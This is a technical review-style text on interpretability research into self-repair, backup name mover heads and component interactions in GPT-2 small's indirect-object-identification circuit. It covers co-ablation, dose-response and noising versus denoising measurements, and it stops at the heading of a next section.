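Node patching lets every later component change its output in response. After an ablation, these changes can partly restore the behaviour, and sometimes they offset most of the damage. Researchers call this self-repair. In GPT-2 small, it makes the three heads that write the answer to an IOI prompt look almost unnecessary.

### The name movers under two measurements

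Patching a name mover's direct connection to the logits while the other heads are frozen greatly reduces the logit difference. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) and let the later heads recompute, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) set the outputs of the three name movers to zero and compared how much each group of heads contributed directly to the logit difference before and after. Subtracting the heads' contributions from the total gives the combined contribution of the MLP blocks and the original input.

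| Source of the logit difference | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |
| MLP blocks and original input | 0.26 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| Total | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The name movers' direct contributions add up to almost the whole logit difference. Ablating all three heads together reduces it by only 0.28, because other heads compensate for nearly all of the loss. The total is similar when the heads are ablated one at a time, with the three separate reductions adding up to only 0.30.

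The eight backups provide only about half of this compensation. The rest comes from other heads, including the two negative name movers. Wang and colleagues found that both suppressed the correct name less after the knockout, and head 10.7 even began to promote it.

The list of eight backup heads is somewhat arbitrary. Wang and colleagues repeated their direct-path test after knocking out the name movers and kept the heads that had an effect above 2% and belonged to no other group. Four of them behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two attend mainly to the repeated name. The knockout cannot change the outputs of heads 9.0 and 9.7, because they share a layer with two of the name movers and come before the third. It can only change how later components use those outputs.

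Gong and colleagues also compared the effect of removing heads together with the sum of their separate effects.

| Heads removed | Sum of separate effects | Effect of removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads lowers the logit difference by 1.9 times the sum of the separate effects. The excess is an interaction effect. Removing the eight backups lowers the logit difference by 0.30 while the name movers are working and by 1.02 once they are gone. With all eleven removed, about half of the original logit difference remains and the model's accuracy on the task is 71%, so other heads can also favour the right name.

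### Where the compensation comes from

Wang and colleagues suspected that backups result from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a model trained without dropout, a 7-billion-parameter member of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family.

The study used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. On each prompt, the researchers ablated one attention layer or MLP block at a time, using replacement activations from 15 other prompts, and measured the logit of the model's preferred token. They expected each ablation to lower the logit by at least the layer's direct contribution, because ablating a layer removes that contribution and may also disrupt later layers. For most layers and prompts, the logit fell by less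 than that.

Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the ablated layer's direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in compensation. Some of the compensation came from a later attention layer that contributed more than usual, and the rest came from late MLP blocks, which normally lower the leading token's logit but lowered it less after the ablation.

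McGrath and colleagues illustrate these two processes with a toy model, y = x + f, in which x normally equals the input u and ablation sets x to zero.

- Under erasure, f = −x. The output is zero before and after the ablation.
- Under self-repair in the strict sense, f is zero while x is intact and equals u when x is missing. The output is u before and after the ablation.

Under both erasure and strict self-repair, x has a nonzero direct effect but a total effect of zero. Under erasure the output never carried the signal, whereas under strict self-repair another component supplies it.

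The IOI circuit contains an erasing component, head 10.7. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) showed that this head, one of the negative name movers, suppresses a token that the model is already predicting. Once the name movers stop promoting "Mary", the right answer, head 10.7 suppresses it less, which accounts for part of the recovery.

Both of those results came from narrow settings or whole-layer ablations. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads in several models on ordinary text, typically a million tokens from The Pile, a large public training dataset. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect:

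self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the lost contribution, so ablating the head improved the prediction.

Some of this recovery needs no later head or MLP block to respond. Before computing the logits, the model applies LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a factor S proportional to its size. A head that promotes the right token often points the same way as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller factor S′, which enlarges everything that remains:

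Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

Rushing and Nanda also traced erasure to individual MLP neurons. A few neurons often did much of the repair, but they differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most active in repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

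The IOI backup heads have also been observed to move names themselves on more general text. "Backup" therefore describes what these heads do on IOI prompts, not a fixed function. One speculative explanation is that several heads can do the same job, and the first to do it also removes the signal that would trigger the others.

Rushing and Nanda thought partial repair was a limited threat to circuit discovery, because the most important components have effects large enough to stand out even when repair reduces them. The name movers are a difficult case for this argument. Their combined direct contribution is 2.52, but their separate ablation effects sum to 0.30, less than the 0.37 for the eight backups.

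### Finding backups by removing what they replace

A test on the intact model can miss a backup. Suppose name movers supply a signal q and a backup b adds only what is missing, so that the output is q + (1 − q)b. While q is 1, changing b has no effect, so neither ablation nor a gradient can distinguish b from a useless head. When q is 0, the output is b. Gong and colleagues use a construction of this kind to motivate conditional co-ablation, which measures how much a head's ablation effect grows after the experimenter removes a chosen set of heads.

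1. Run the intact model and record its logits, z₀.
2. Ablate one candidate head, u, and record the logits, z_u.
3. Ablate S alone and record the logits, z_S.
4. Ablate S and u together and record the logits, z_Su.
5. Compute score(u) = E(z_S − z_Su) − E(z₀ − z_u).

The function E measures the size of a change in the logits. If token i has probability p_i in the intact model and its logit changes by v_i, then

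E(v) = Σ p_i (v_i − v̄)², where v̄ = Σ p_i v_i,

averaged over prompts. This is the variance of the changes, weighted by the model's own probabilities. It ignores any shift that affects all logits equally, because such a shift leaves the probabilities unchanged. The score needs no information about which answer is right, but the experimenter must already know which heads to put in S.

Gong and colleagues put the three name movers in S and ranked the other 141 heads. They scored each ranking by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. Random ranking gives 0.5.

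| How heads are ranked | State of the model | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head | Intact | 0.603 |
| AtP* GradDrop, a gradient-based estimate of that effect | Intact | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating the head | Name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Both | 0.941 |
| Correlation between the head's output size and the name movers' | Intact | 0.93 |
| Change in the head's direct contribution to the logit difference | Both | 0.971 |

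The 0.665 is the best result among methods that estimate a head's effect in the intact model, but looking for heads that are active together with the name movers reaches 0.93, also without an ablation. This works because real backups have some activity in the intact model, which the toy example rules out. The 0.971 is partly due to how Wang and colleagues chose the backups, since they used the heads' direct effects after the knockout. The conditional ranking scores 0.941, but only four of the eight backups are in its top eight.

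As a control, Gong and colleagues tested whether any comparable damage would expose the same heads. They chose, from 5,000 random sets of three heads, the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much removing them damaged the task and shifted the logits. Using these sets as S gave an average ROC-AUC of about 0.40, slightly worse than chance. The loss of the name movers in particular therefore exposes the backups.

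The researchers next tested whether the backups' responses sustain the behaviour. They removed the name movers and held other heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that those heads could not respond to the removal. Holding the eight documented backups lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Holding the top eight heads from the conditional ranking lowered it by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads.

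Backups also explain why a faithful circuit can be incomplete. Wang and colleagues built a simple IOI circuit without backup or negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while that of their 26-head circuit differed by 0.46. However, knocking out classes of heads damaged the simple circuit far more than it damaged the full model.

Gong and colleagues scored one case of this test by measuring how much removing the name movers lowers the logit difference in the circuit and in the full model, then taking the gap between the two drops. For a circuit without the backups, the gap was 0.47. Adding the top eight heads from the conditional ranking reduced it to 0.24, while adding eight random heads gave 0.50. Adding heads ranked only by their effect after the removal reduced the gap further, to 0.18, but knocking out these heads reproduced the effects of losing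 the documented backups much less closely. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the right heads.

The evidence from other models is more limited, because no one has identified their backups independently. In eight models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B, Gong and colleagues removed four induction heads and then ten more heads chosen by each method. They measured how much worse each model became at continuing a repeated sequence. The heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than random ones in all eight models, 6.7 times as much on average across model families. But the heads chosen by AtP* GradDrop, which uses only the intact model, averaged 6.86 times as much. The experiment shows that conditional co-ablation finds heads that matter, but not that finding them requires removing the first four.

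### Do backups switch on?

Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant components that an ablation activates. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that these components already oppose the signal in the intact model, and that ablation only releases this opposition. A single deletion cannot distinguish the two accounts, because a component that switches on and one that responds in proportion to the change can produce the same result. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal gradually.

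They asked four instruction-tuned models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, to judge statements true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one attribute. In each model the researchers identified a core of one or two MLP neurons that carried between 53% and 57% of the effect on the verdict. They then set the core's activation to

a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ,

where m is the midpoint between its activations on the two statements and Δ is its activation on the partner minus its activation on the current statement. The dose λ is 1 in the intact model. At 0 the core no longer distinguishes the statements, and at −1 it has the partner's activation.

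At each dose they measured how much a later unit contributes to the right verdict. They gave the unit the activation it would have on the partner statement, with the partner's core moved equally far towards the midpoint, and recorded how far the model's preference for the right verdict fell. Most of the units were single MLP neurons, and the rest were directions in the weights of attention heads or MLP blocks. For doses between −1 and 1, the contribution approximately followed a straight line:

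E(λ) = own + γλ

The slope γ measures how a unit responds to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay. One neuron in the Gemma model has an own value of −0.33 on true statements and a slope of −0.73. On the fitted line, it lowers the margin for the right verdict by 1.06 in the intact model, but by only 0.33 when the core's signal is removed. An experimenter who deleted the signal would measure 0.73 of compensation, even though the neuron follows the same rule with and without the signal.

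Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the results at 0.5 and −0.5, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model.

On this view, every standard ablation is a dose that the experimenter did not choose. Replacing the core's activation with a value v gives

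λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ.

Zero ablation gives a dose of 2m/Δ, which varies across pairs of statements. Resample ablation from a balanced set of statements gives a dose near 1 or near −1, depending on whether the replacement came from a statement of the same kind. Some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda called noise could therefore come from uneven doses.

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the IOI circuit with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Ten of the heads they list in the circuit are in later layers and can respond. Seven of these follow the law, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 has the steepest slope, at −0.89, seven times as steep as the next. Name mover 10.0 is among the seven, so it compensates for 9.6 and 9.9.

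Only four of the eight backup heads listed by Wang and colleagues follow this law (10.2, 10.10, 11.2 and 11.9). Heads 10.1 and 10.6 showed no measurable response, and 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as the core. A negative slope means that a head adds less when the name movers' signal is strong, not that it lowers the logit difference overall. As a group, the backups add 0.57 to the logit difference in the intact model.

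Gong and colleagues' own data fit a proportional response. When they reduced the name movers' outputs in steps of a quarter, the average damage from also ablating one backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. These increases are almost equal and show no sign of a threshold. However, the average could rise this smoothly even if individual heads switched on at different points on different prompts. The same is true of the averages behind the dose law.

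The evidence that the response is gradual is stronger than the evidence that it is exactly linear. The test doses lay between the fitted ones, and a simple curve predicted the responses to them better than a straight line did. Beyond a dose of −1, the response levels off. The main experiment covers one task and measures the verdict at a single token, and the researchers chose units whose weights link them to words for truth or falsehood. The results for heads come from only ten heads in one small model, and dropping the intact-model measurements changes which of them pass. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that a component with almost no response in the intact model could still activate under ablation, which would be the switching they deny.

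### What it means to call a backup necessary

The two accounts differ over how backups work, but both have to fit the same ablation results. In the intact model, ablating one backup head lowers the logit difference by an average of 0.05 out of 2.57, so there is little evidence that any single backup is necessary. With the name movers ablated, removing one backup still lowers the logit difference by an average of only about 0.10, but removing all eight lowers it by 1.02. The evidence that backups become necessary once the name movers are gone is therefore much stronger for the group than for each head in it.

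If backup components stay inactive until other components fail, an explanation of how the intact model answers can leave them out. They become necessary when particular components fail, so a claim that a component is necessary should name the components whose loss it assumes. Gong and colleagues therefore want circuit explanations to describe how responsibility shifts when part of a circuit fails.

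If Ahmad and colleagues are right, the same heads belong in the description of the intact model, because the name movers' signal already suppresses their contribution there. The growth in a head's ablation effect would then measure an existing connection under unusual conditions, and would not show that the head had gained a new function.

Head 10.7's contribution to repair is not evidence that the head is necessary. It helps after the knockout largely by suppressing the correct name less, and the intact circuit would favour that name more strongly without it. Weaker suppression cannot explain the whole recovery, though, because something must still write "Mary" to the output once the name movers are gone. The backups' direct contribution of 1.68 shows that they do much of this writing, so they provide a working alternative whether they switch on or respond in proportion.

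That alternative also weakens the claim that the name movers are necessary. Their direct effects show that the three heads write most of the answer in the intact model, but the model still has a logit difference of 2.29 without them. If that counts as performing the task, none of the three is necessary.

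## Why effects measured one at a time do not add up

Removing the name movers and their backups together from GPT-2 small hurts performance on the IOI task far more than the sum of the effects of removing each group alone. A component's measured effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing, so patching several units together can reverse a conclusion drawn from patching them separately.

### Noising measures a component in its surroundings

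*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the results of noising and denoising a component differ by a single interaction term. Let a be the clean prompt and a′ the corrupted one, and let M(a) and M(a′) be component M's outputs on them. The derivation compares the model's score, such as the logit difference, in four runs.

- Y(a) is the score in the clean run.
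- Y(a′) is the score in the corrupted run.
- Y(a, M(a′)) is the score in the clean run with M's corrupted output patched in, which is noising.
- Y(a′, M(a)) is the score in the corrupted run with M's clean output patched in, which is denoising.

These scores define three quantities:

NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

INT = NIE − PIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a)) + Y(a′)

Noising measures the natural indirect effect (NIE), and denoising measures the pure indirect effect (PIE). Both compare M's clean output with its corrupted output, but noising does so while the rest of the model works from the clean prompt, and denoising does so while the rest works from the corrupted one. The interaction (INT) is NIE minus PIE. A positive value means that M's output has more effect when the rest of the model works from the clean prompt.

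These names follow a convention that goes back to Robins and Greenland. Pearl defines the natural indirect effect with the treatment held at its baseline, so it corresponds to what Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the PIE. Two papers can therefore use the same name for the results of opposite patches.

Suppose a gate takes one input from M and one from the rest of the model, and both inputs are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

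| Gate | Clean | Corrupted | M noised | M denoised | PIE | INT | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the OR gate, M alone can produce the output, but noising it has no effect because the other input is still 1. The same is true in the copying network, whose output is the larger of two copies. In the AND gate, M alone produces no output, but noising it removes the whole output. The output M produces alone equals the output lost by noising it only if the inputs add.

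Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe the interaction as inflating or deflating the effect that researchers thought they were measuring. That is fair if the aim is to isolate what passes through M. But for a claim of single necessity, the right quantity is the noising effect with the interaction included, because removing M from the OR gate does no harm. A noising effect of zero can mean that M does nothing (PIE = 0, INT = 0) or that M does the job and something else does it too (PIE = 1, INT = −1), and the decomposition distinguishes these cases.

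Interactions do not require anything as sharp as a logic gate. M adds its output to the residual stream, and later layers respond to the total. Suppose the score is the square of that total, and M and the rest of the model each contribute 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The clean run then scores 4, the corrupted run scores 0, and each patched run scores 1. Noising gives an effect of 3 and denoising an effect of 1, so the interaction is 2. The general formula is

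INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B.

Here δ_M is the change in M's output between the two prompts, and δ_B is the change in everything that reaches the same point in the stream by other routes. H̄ is the matrix of the score's second derivatives, averaged over the region between the four runs. In the squaring example, both changes are 1 and the second derivative is 2. The interaction disappears if either change is zero or if the two effects add. It tends to be small when the prompts are similar, because both changes are then small.

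### What noising and denoising each miss

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) apply the same logic to edges in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They distinguish three ways in which signals from several earlier components can combine at a later one.

- In an AND gate, the receiver affects the output only if every incoming edge is intact.
- In an OR gate, one intact edge is enough.
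- In an ADDER gate, each edge makes its own contribution.

The asymmetry that Heimersheim and Nanda described for components therefore also applies to edges. Noising cannot find all the edges of an OR gate, and denoising cannot find all the edges of an AND gate. Either method can find every edge of an ADDER gate, because each edge has its own effect.

Chen and colleagues use this to sort edges. They build one circuit by noising and another by denoising, then label an edge AND if it appears only in the noising circuit, OR if it appears only in the denoising circuit, and ADDER if it appears in both. To check the labels on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, they removed one or two edges into the same receiver and measured how much the model's predicted probabilities changed. Removing two AND edges changed the probabilities about as much as removing one. Removing one OR edge changed them little. Removing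 two ADDER edges changed them much more than removing one.

The labels also fit the known roles of the heads. AND gates usually join heads with different functions. An induction head, for example, needs signals from both duplicate token heads and previous token heads. OR gates usually join heads with the same function, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head.

The number of edges of each type is less informative, because it depends on the search method. One method finds nearly equal numbers of all three types in GPT-2 small, while another finds far more ADDER edges. The labels also depend on the sizes of the two circuits. If the noising circuit is much larger, it includes ADDER edges that the denoising circuit leaves out, and the procedure mislabels them as AND edges. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure also cannot identify XOR gates. If both inputs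 to an XOR gate are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, its output is 0 in both runs, but patching either input alone in either run changes the output to 1. The edges therefore appear in both circuits, and the procedure labels them ADDER.

The gates also show why a circuit can pass one test of quality and fail another. The smallest circuit with the best faithfulness contains all AND and ADDER edges and one edge from each OR gate. The smallest circuit whose removal does the most damage contains all OR and ADDER edges but only one edge from each AND gate, because cutting one AND edge disables the whole gate. Removing a circuit can therefore do the most possible damage even if the circuit leaves out edges that are individually necessary.

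### Overdetermination

An OR gate is an example of what philosophers call overdetermination, in which an effect has several causes and each would have been enough on its own. Aaron Mueller's *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* illustrates this with a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and both rocks hit it at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown. So if a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, neither throw counts as a cause.

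Ablating one component at a time can make two components each look unnecessary when either one is enough, even if they are not identical. Suppose one neuron responds to geographical terms, another responds to political terms, and both feed a third neuron that promotes country names. If either input takes the third neuron close to its maximum, removing one has little effect on prompts that contain both kinds of term. A more varied set of prompts could reveal both inputs, because some prompts would activate only one of them.

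Backup heads fit a different pattern, called preemption, in which Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives. Preemption is easier to investigate than overdetermination, which gives researchers no component to start from. With preemption, they can ablate the components they have already found and look for others that become important. Besides ablating a component where it is active, Mueller recommends injecting its active value where it is normally inactive.

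In 2024 Mueller noted that no one had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components cause the same effect, their contributions usually add, so each one can still be detected. The OR edges in GPT-2 small are candidates for overdetermination, because each makes a clear difference in a corrupted run but little difference in a clean one.

Effects also do not always carry through a chain. For example, a boulder rolling towards a hiker causes the hiker to duck, and ducking causes the hiker to survive, but the boulder does not cause the hiker to survive. Similarly, component A in a network can strongly affect component B, and B can strongly affect the output, while patching A leaves the output unchanged. Large effects on both edges therefore do not show that A is necessary.

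### How much the two measurements disagree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the NIE and PIE of every attention head in several models and compared how the two measures rank the heads. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Task | Model | How the corrupted prompt differs | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
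| IOI | GPT-2 small | The two names change places | 0.919 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | The start year becomes 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | Three unrelated names replace the originals | 0.509 |
| IOI | GPT-2 medium | Three unrelated names replace the originals | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 XL | The start year becomes 01 | 0.10 |

The two IOI results for GPT-2 small are the clearest evidence that the choice of prompt matters, because the task and model are the same. Agreement falls from 0.919 to 0.509 when the corrupted prompt uses unrelated names, as expected from the curvature formula. Gradually moving the outputs of six IOI heads from their clean to their corrupted values also increased the interaction, roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

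In the IOI circuit, the measurements disagree even for the important heads. A low correlation alone would not show this, because it is calculated over every head in the model, including many with effects close to zero, whose order means little.

Transformers compiled with Tracr, a common type of test model, have almost no interactions. Tracr turns a written program into a transformer's weights, so researchers know the correct circuit in advance. It gives each variable its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so the effects of a component and its surroundings usually add. In 99 of the 129 Tracr programs in a benchmark called InterpBench, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. A circuit-finding method can therefore do well on these models without handling the interactions found in trained models.

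### The IOI heads that each measurement misses

The next table gives results for seven heads in GPT-2 small, averaged over 1,000 pairs of prompts. The corrupted prompts use three unrelated names.

| Head | Role | PIE (denoising) | INT | NIE (noising) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.821 | −0.443 | 0.378 |
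| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 |
| 7.9 | S-inhibition | 0.197 | 0.794 | 0.991 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

Noising understates the importance of the heads that write the answer. Head 9.6 ranks second of the 144 heads under denoising but 142nd under noising, where replacing its output improves the logit difference. The four backup heads that behave most like name movers rank between 4th and 12th under denoising and between 15th and 128th under noising. Head 9.9 has the largest pure effect of any head, but its effect under noising is only 11% as large.

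If a circuit consists of the 26 top-ranked heads, noising includes all nine heads that detect the repeated name (the duplicate token, induction and previous token heads), whereas denoising includes only head 5.5. These heads resemble inputs to an AND gate. Restoring one head's clean output has little effect because the others still process the corrupted prompt, in which no name repeats. For example, a previous token head's clean output records that "John" came just before a certain word, but an induction head has no later "John" to match with it.

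Head 10.7 fits neither pattern. Its pure effect is harmful, but it does less harm in clean surroundings, so its interaction is positive. Duplicate token heads also have positive interactions, but theirs are positive because their help depends on other heads. The sign of an interaction alone therefore can't identify a head's role.

### Patching several components at once

For two components A and B, let Y(∅) be the clean score, Y(A) the score with A noised and Y(A, B) the score with both noised. Then

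Y(∅) − Y(A, B) = NIE(A) + NIE(B) + xINT(A, B),

xINT(A, B) = Y(A) + Y(B) − Y(A, B) − Y(∅).

The last term, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues call a cross-interaction, is the amount by which noising one component changes the effect of noising the other. For a larger group, the joint effect is the sum of the separate effects plus a cross-interaction for every subset of two or more components. The cross-interaction for a set T is

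xINT(T) = −Σ (−1)^(|T|−|R|) Y(R),

where the sum runs over every subset R of T, including the empty set and T itself, and the bars give the number of components in a set. This is the part of T's joint effect that its smaller subsets do not explain. Three components have four such terms, and the 26 heads of the IOI circuit have more than 67 million.

The cross-interaction has the opposite sign from a single component's INT. Noising either input to an OR gate has no effect, but noising both has an effect of 1, so the cross-interaction is +1. For an AND gate it is −1, because noising either input or both has an effect of 1. The signs differ because INT is a component's effect in clean surroundings minus its effect in corrupted ones, whereas the cross-interaction is the change in its effect when another component goes from clean to corrupted.

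In the greater-than circuit of a trained model, ablating the early block MLP 1 alone lowers the score by 0.374, and ablating the next block, MLP 2, alone lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects. This excess is the cross-interaction. The two blocks partly overlap in function, so single ablations understate how much the model depends on the pair.

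Cross-interactions also show that the IOI backups differ from one another. Three of the four that most resemble name movers (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are working. But when the name movers are ablated, head 10.2's noising effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 goes from harming the task by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. Both heads also responded in the experiments that varied the name movers' signal gradually. Single-head interactions would not have identified them, since INT is only −0.07 for head 10.2 and close to zero for head 11.2.

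The researchers replaced the outputs of different groups of heads with their outputs on the corrupted prompts. The most surprising result came from removing the whole circuit.

| Heads ablated | Fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 heads in the circuit | 4.75 |
| The 118 heads outside it | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Ablating every head does less damage than ablating only the circuit, and this was true for 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The cross-interaction between the circuit and the other heads is −2.52. Ablating the other heads lowers performance by 1.44 when the circuit is intact. After the circuit has been ablated, the other heads push the model towards the wrong name, so ablating them too raises performance by 1.08.

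Researchers often argue that a circuit is necessary because removing it destroys a behaviour. This result still shows that the 26 heads are jointly necessary, but the size of the fall in performance does not measure what the circuit contributes, because part of the fall comes from the remaining heads working in conditions that the intact model does not produce. The result also shows that removing more of the model does not always do more damage.

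### What single patches leave undetermined

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, ask which interactions an experimenter could detect from single patches alone. Suppose there is an edge from component A to component B, their outputs are single numbers a and b, and B responds linearly to A, so that b = ma + c. Patching A makes B recompute, so the pair (a, b) moves along that line. Patching B leaves A at its clean value a₀, so the pair moves along the line a = a₀. Single patches can therefore only produce pairs on these two lines, no matter how many values the experimenter tries.

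The expression

g = (a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

is zero everywhere on both lines. Anyone can therefore add a multiple of g to an account of how the model turns a and b into its output without changing a single prediction about these experiments. Suppose B = 0.5A and the clean value of A is 1.

| Intervention | a | b | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Set A to 0 and let B recompute | 0 | 0 | 0 |
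| Set B to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 0 and hold B at its clean value | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The last intervention distinguishes between explanations that fit the results of all the single patches equally well. It corrupts every path from A to the output except those that pass through B.

The number of possibilities that single patches cannot distinguish grows quickly with the number of components. If the output can be any cubic polynomial of two components' values, the polynomial has 10 coefficients. Single patches determine at most 7 independent combinations of them, leaving at least 30% undetermined. With five components, there are 56 coefficients and single patches determine at most 16 combinations, leaving at least 71.4% undetermined.

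These percentages apply only when B responds linearly to A. If B responds through a softmax, as in attention, no polynomial interaction is completely hidden. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, Kadu and colleagues found that every cubic interaction was at least slightly detectable with single patches. Some were much harder to detect this way, though. In 171 of the runs, the mean square of the interaction g was more than ten times as large when the experimenters patched both components as when they patched one. These results show how well an experiment could detect such an interaction, not whether the model contains one.

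### The four-point test

To look for an actual interaction, Kadu and colleagues test whether B's effect stays the same after A changes. Y(u, v) is the score when u replaces A's output and v replaces B's, and "clean" marks an output held at its clean value.

1. Measure Y(clean, clean) and Y(clean, v). Their difference is B's ordinary patching effect.
2. Measure Y(u, clean) and Y(u, v). Their difference is B's effect once A has changed.
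3. Subtract one effect from the other:

T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, clean) − Y(clean, v) + Y(clean, clean)

If T is zero, B's effect carries over exactly. Single patches give only the two scores in the first step. Patching A alone does not give Y(u, clean), because the model then recomputes B.

The researchers paired each of the four S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit with each of three name movers, and applied the test with the name mover as B. For each pair, they tried 256 combinations of replacement outputs on each of three prompts. They kept the 31 of 36 cases that passed their checks. In the median case, the typical size of T was 0.007 logits, or 2.62% of the name mover's typical effect. T was larger for some combinations, with a median worst case of 17.4%.

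A preregistered repeat on 24 new prompts met both of its criteria for a small T in all eight sentence templates. One criterion required T to be below 1% of the full range of the name mover's effect, which includes exaggerated outputs and is about 6.5 times the typical effect. T could therefore have reached about 6.5% of the typical effect and still passed. The comparison with control heads was inconclusive because most of the controls' values were too small to distinguish from numerical noise. Since the plan required every criterion to pass, Kadu and colleagues treat the whole result as exploratory.

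The small deviation is compatible with the large interactions in the same circuit because the experiments change different things. S-inhibition heads work mainly through the name movers' attention, and the four-point test blocks this route by setting the name mover's output directly. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated S-inhibition head 8.6 and let later heads recompute, the harm done by negative name mover 10.7 fell by half, from 1.25 to 0.62. When they measured single-head interactions, they also held the chosen head's output fixed, but they switched everything around it from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, whereas the four-point test changes only one other head.

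The 2.62% therefore supports only the claim that once the outputs of an S-inhibition head and a name mover are set, their effects on the logits nearly add. It does not show that the name mover would behave the same way if the S-inhibition head failed. The researchers also could not have calculated the figure from single patches. When they fitted a cubic model to the single-patch data and used it to predict T, its median error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for guessing zero.

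### When a single measurement is enough

The effect of noising one component can support the claim that the model needs that component when the rest of the model is intact, without any assumption about how components interact. Interactions become a problem when researchers use the same number to rank components by what they can do, to predict the effect of removing a group, or to describe a model that is already missing other components.

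Denoising the same unit takes little compute and helps check whether its effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. The comparison should cover individual prompts as well as averages, because for 22 of the 26 IOI heads, the standard deviation of the pure effect across prompts was larger than its mean. Even when the two measurements agree, a component's effect may not add to that of another particular component, as with head 11.2. Testing a claim about a group requires a run that patches the whole group together. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 groups of three, so in practice researchers have to choose groups using what they already know about the heads' functions.

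Using similar clean and corrupted prompts makes interactions smaller, but it can also hide parts of the circuit. When the corrupted IOI prompt only swaps the names, noising and denoising give nearly the same results, and none of the four induction heads ranks in the top 26 under noising. Induction head 5.5 ranks second under noising if the corrupted prompt uses unrelated names instead. Almost all of that head's effect is interaction, so an experiment designed to avoid interactions would miss it.

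## Automated edge search and circuits that are not unique

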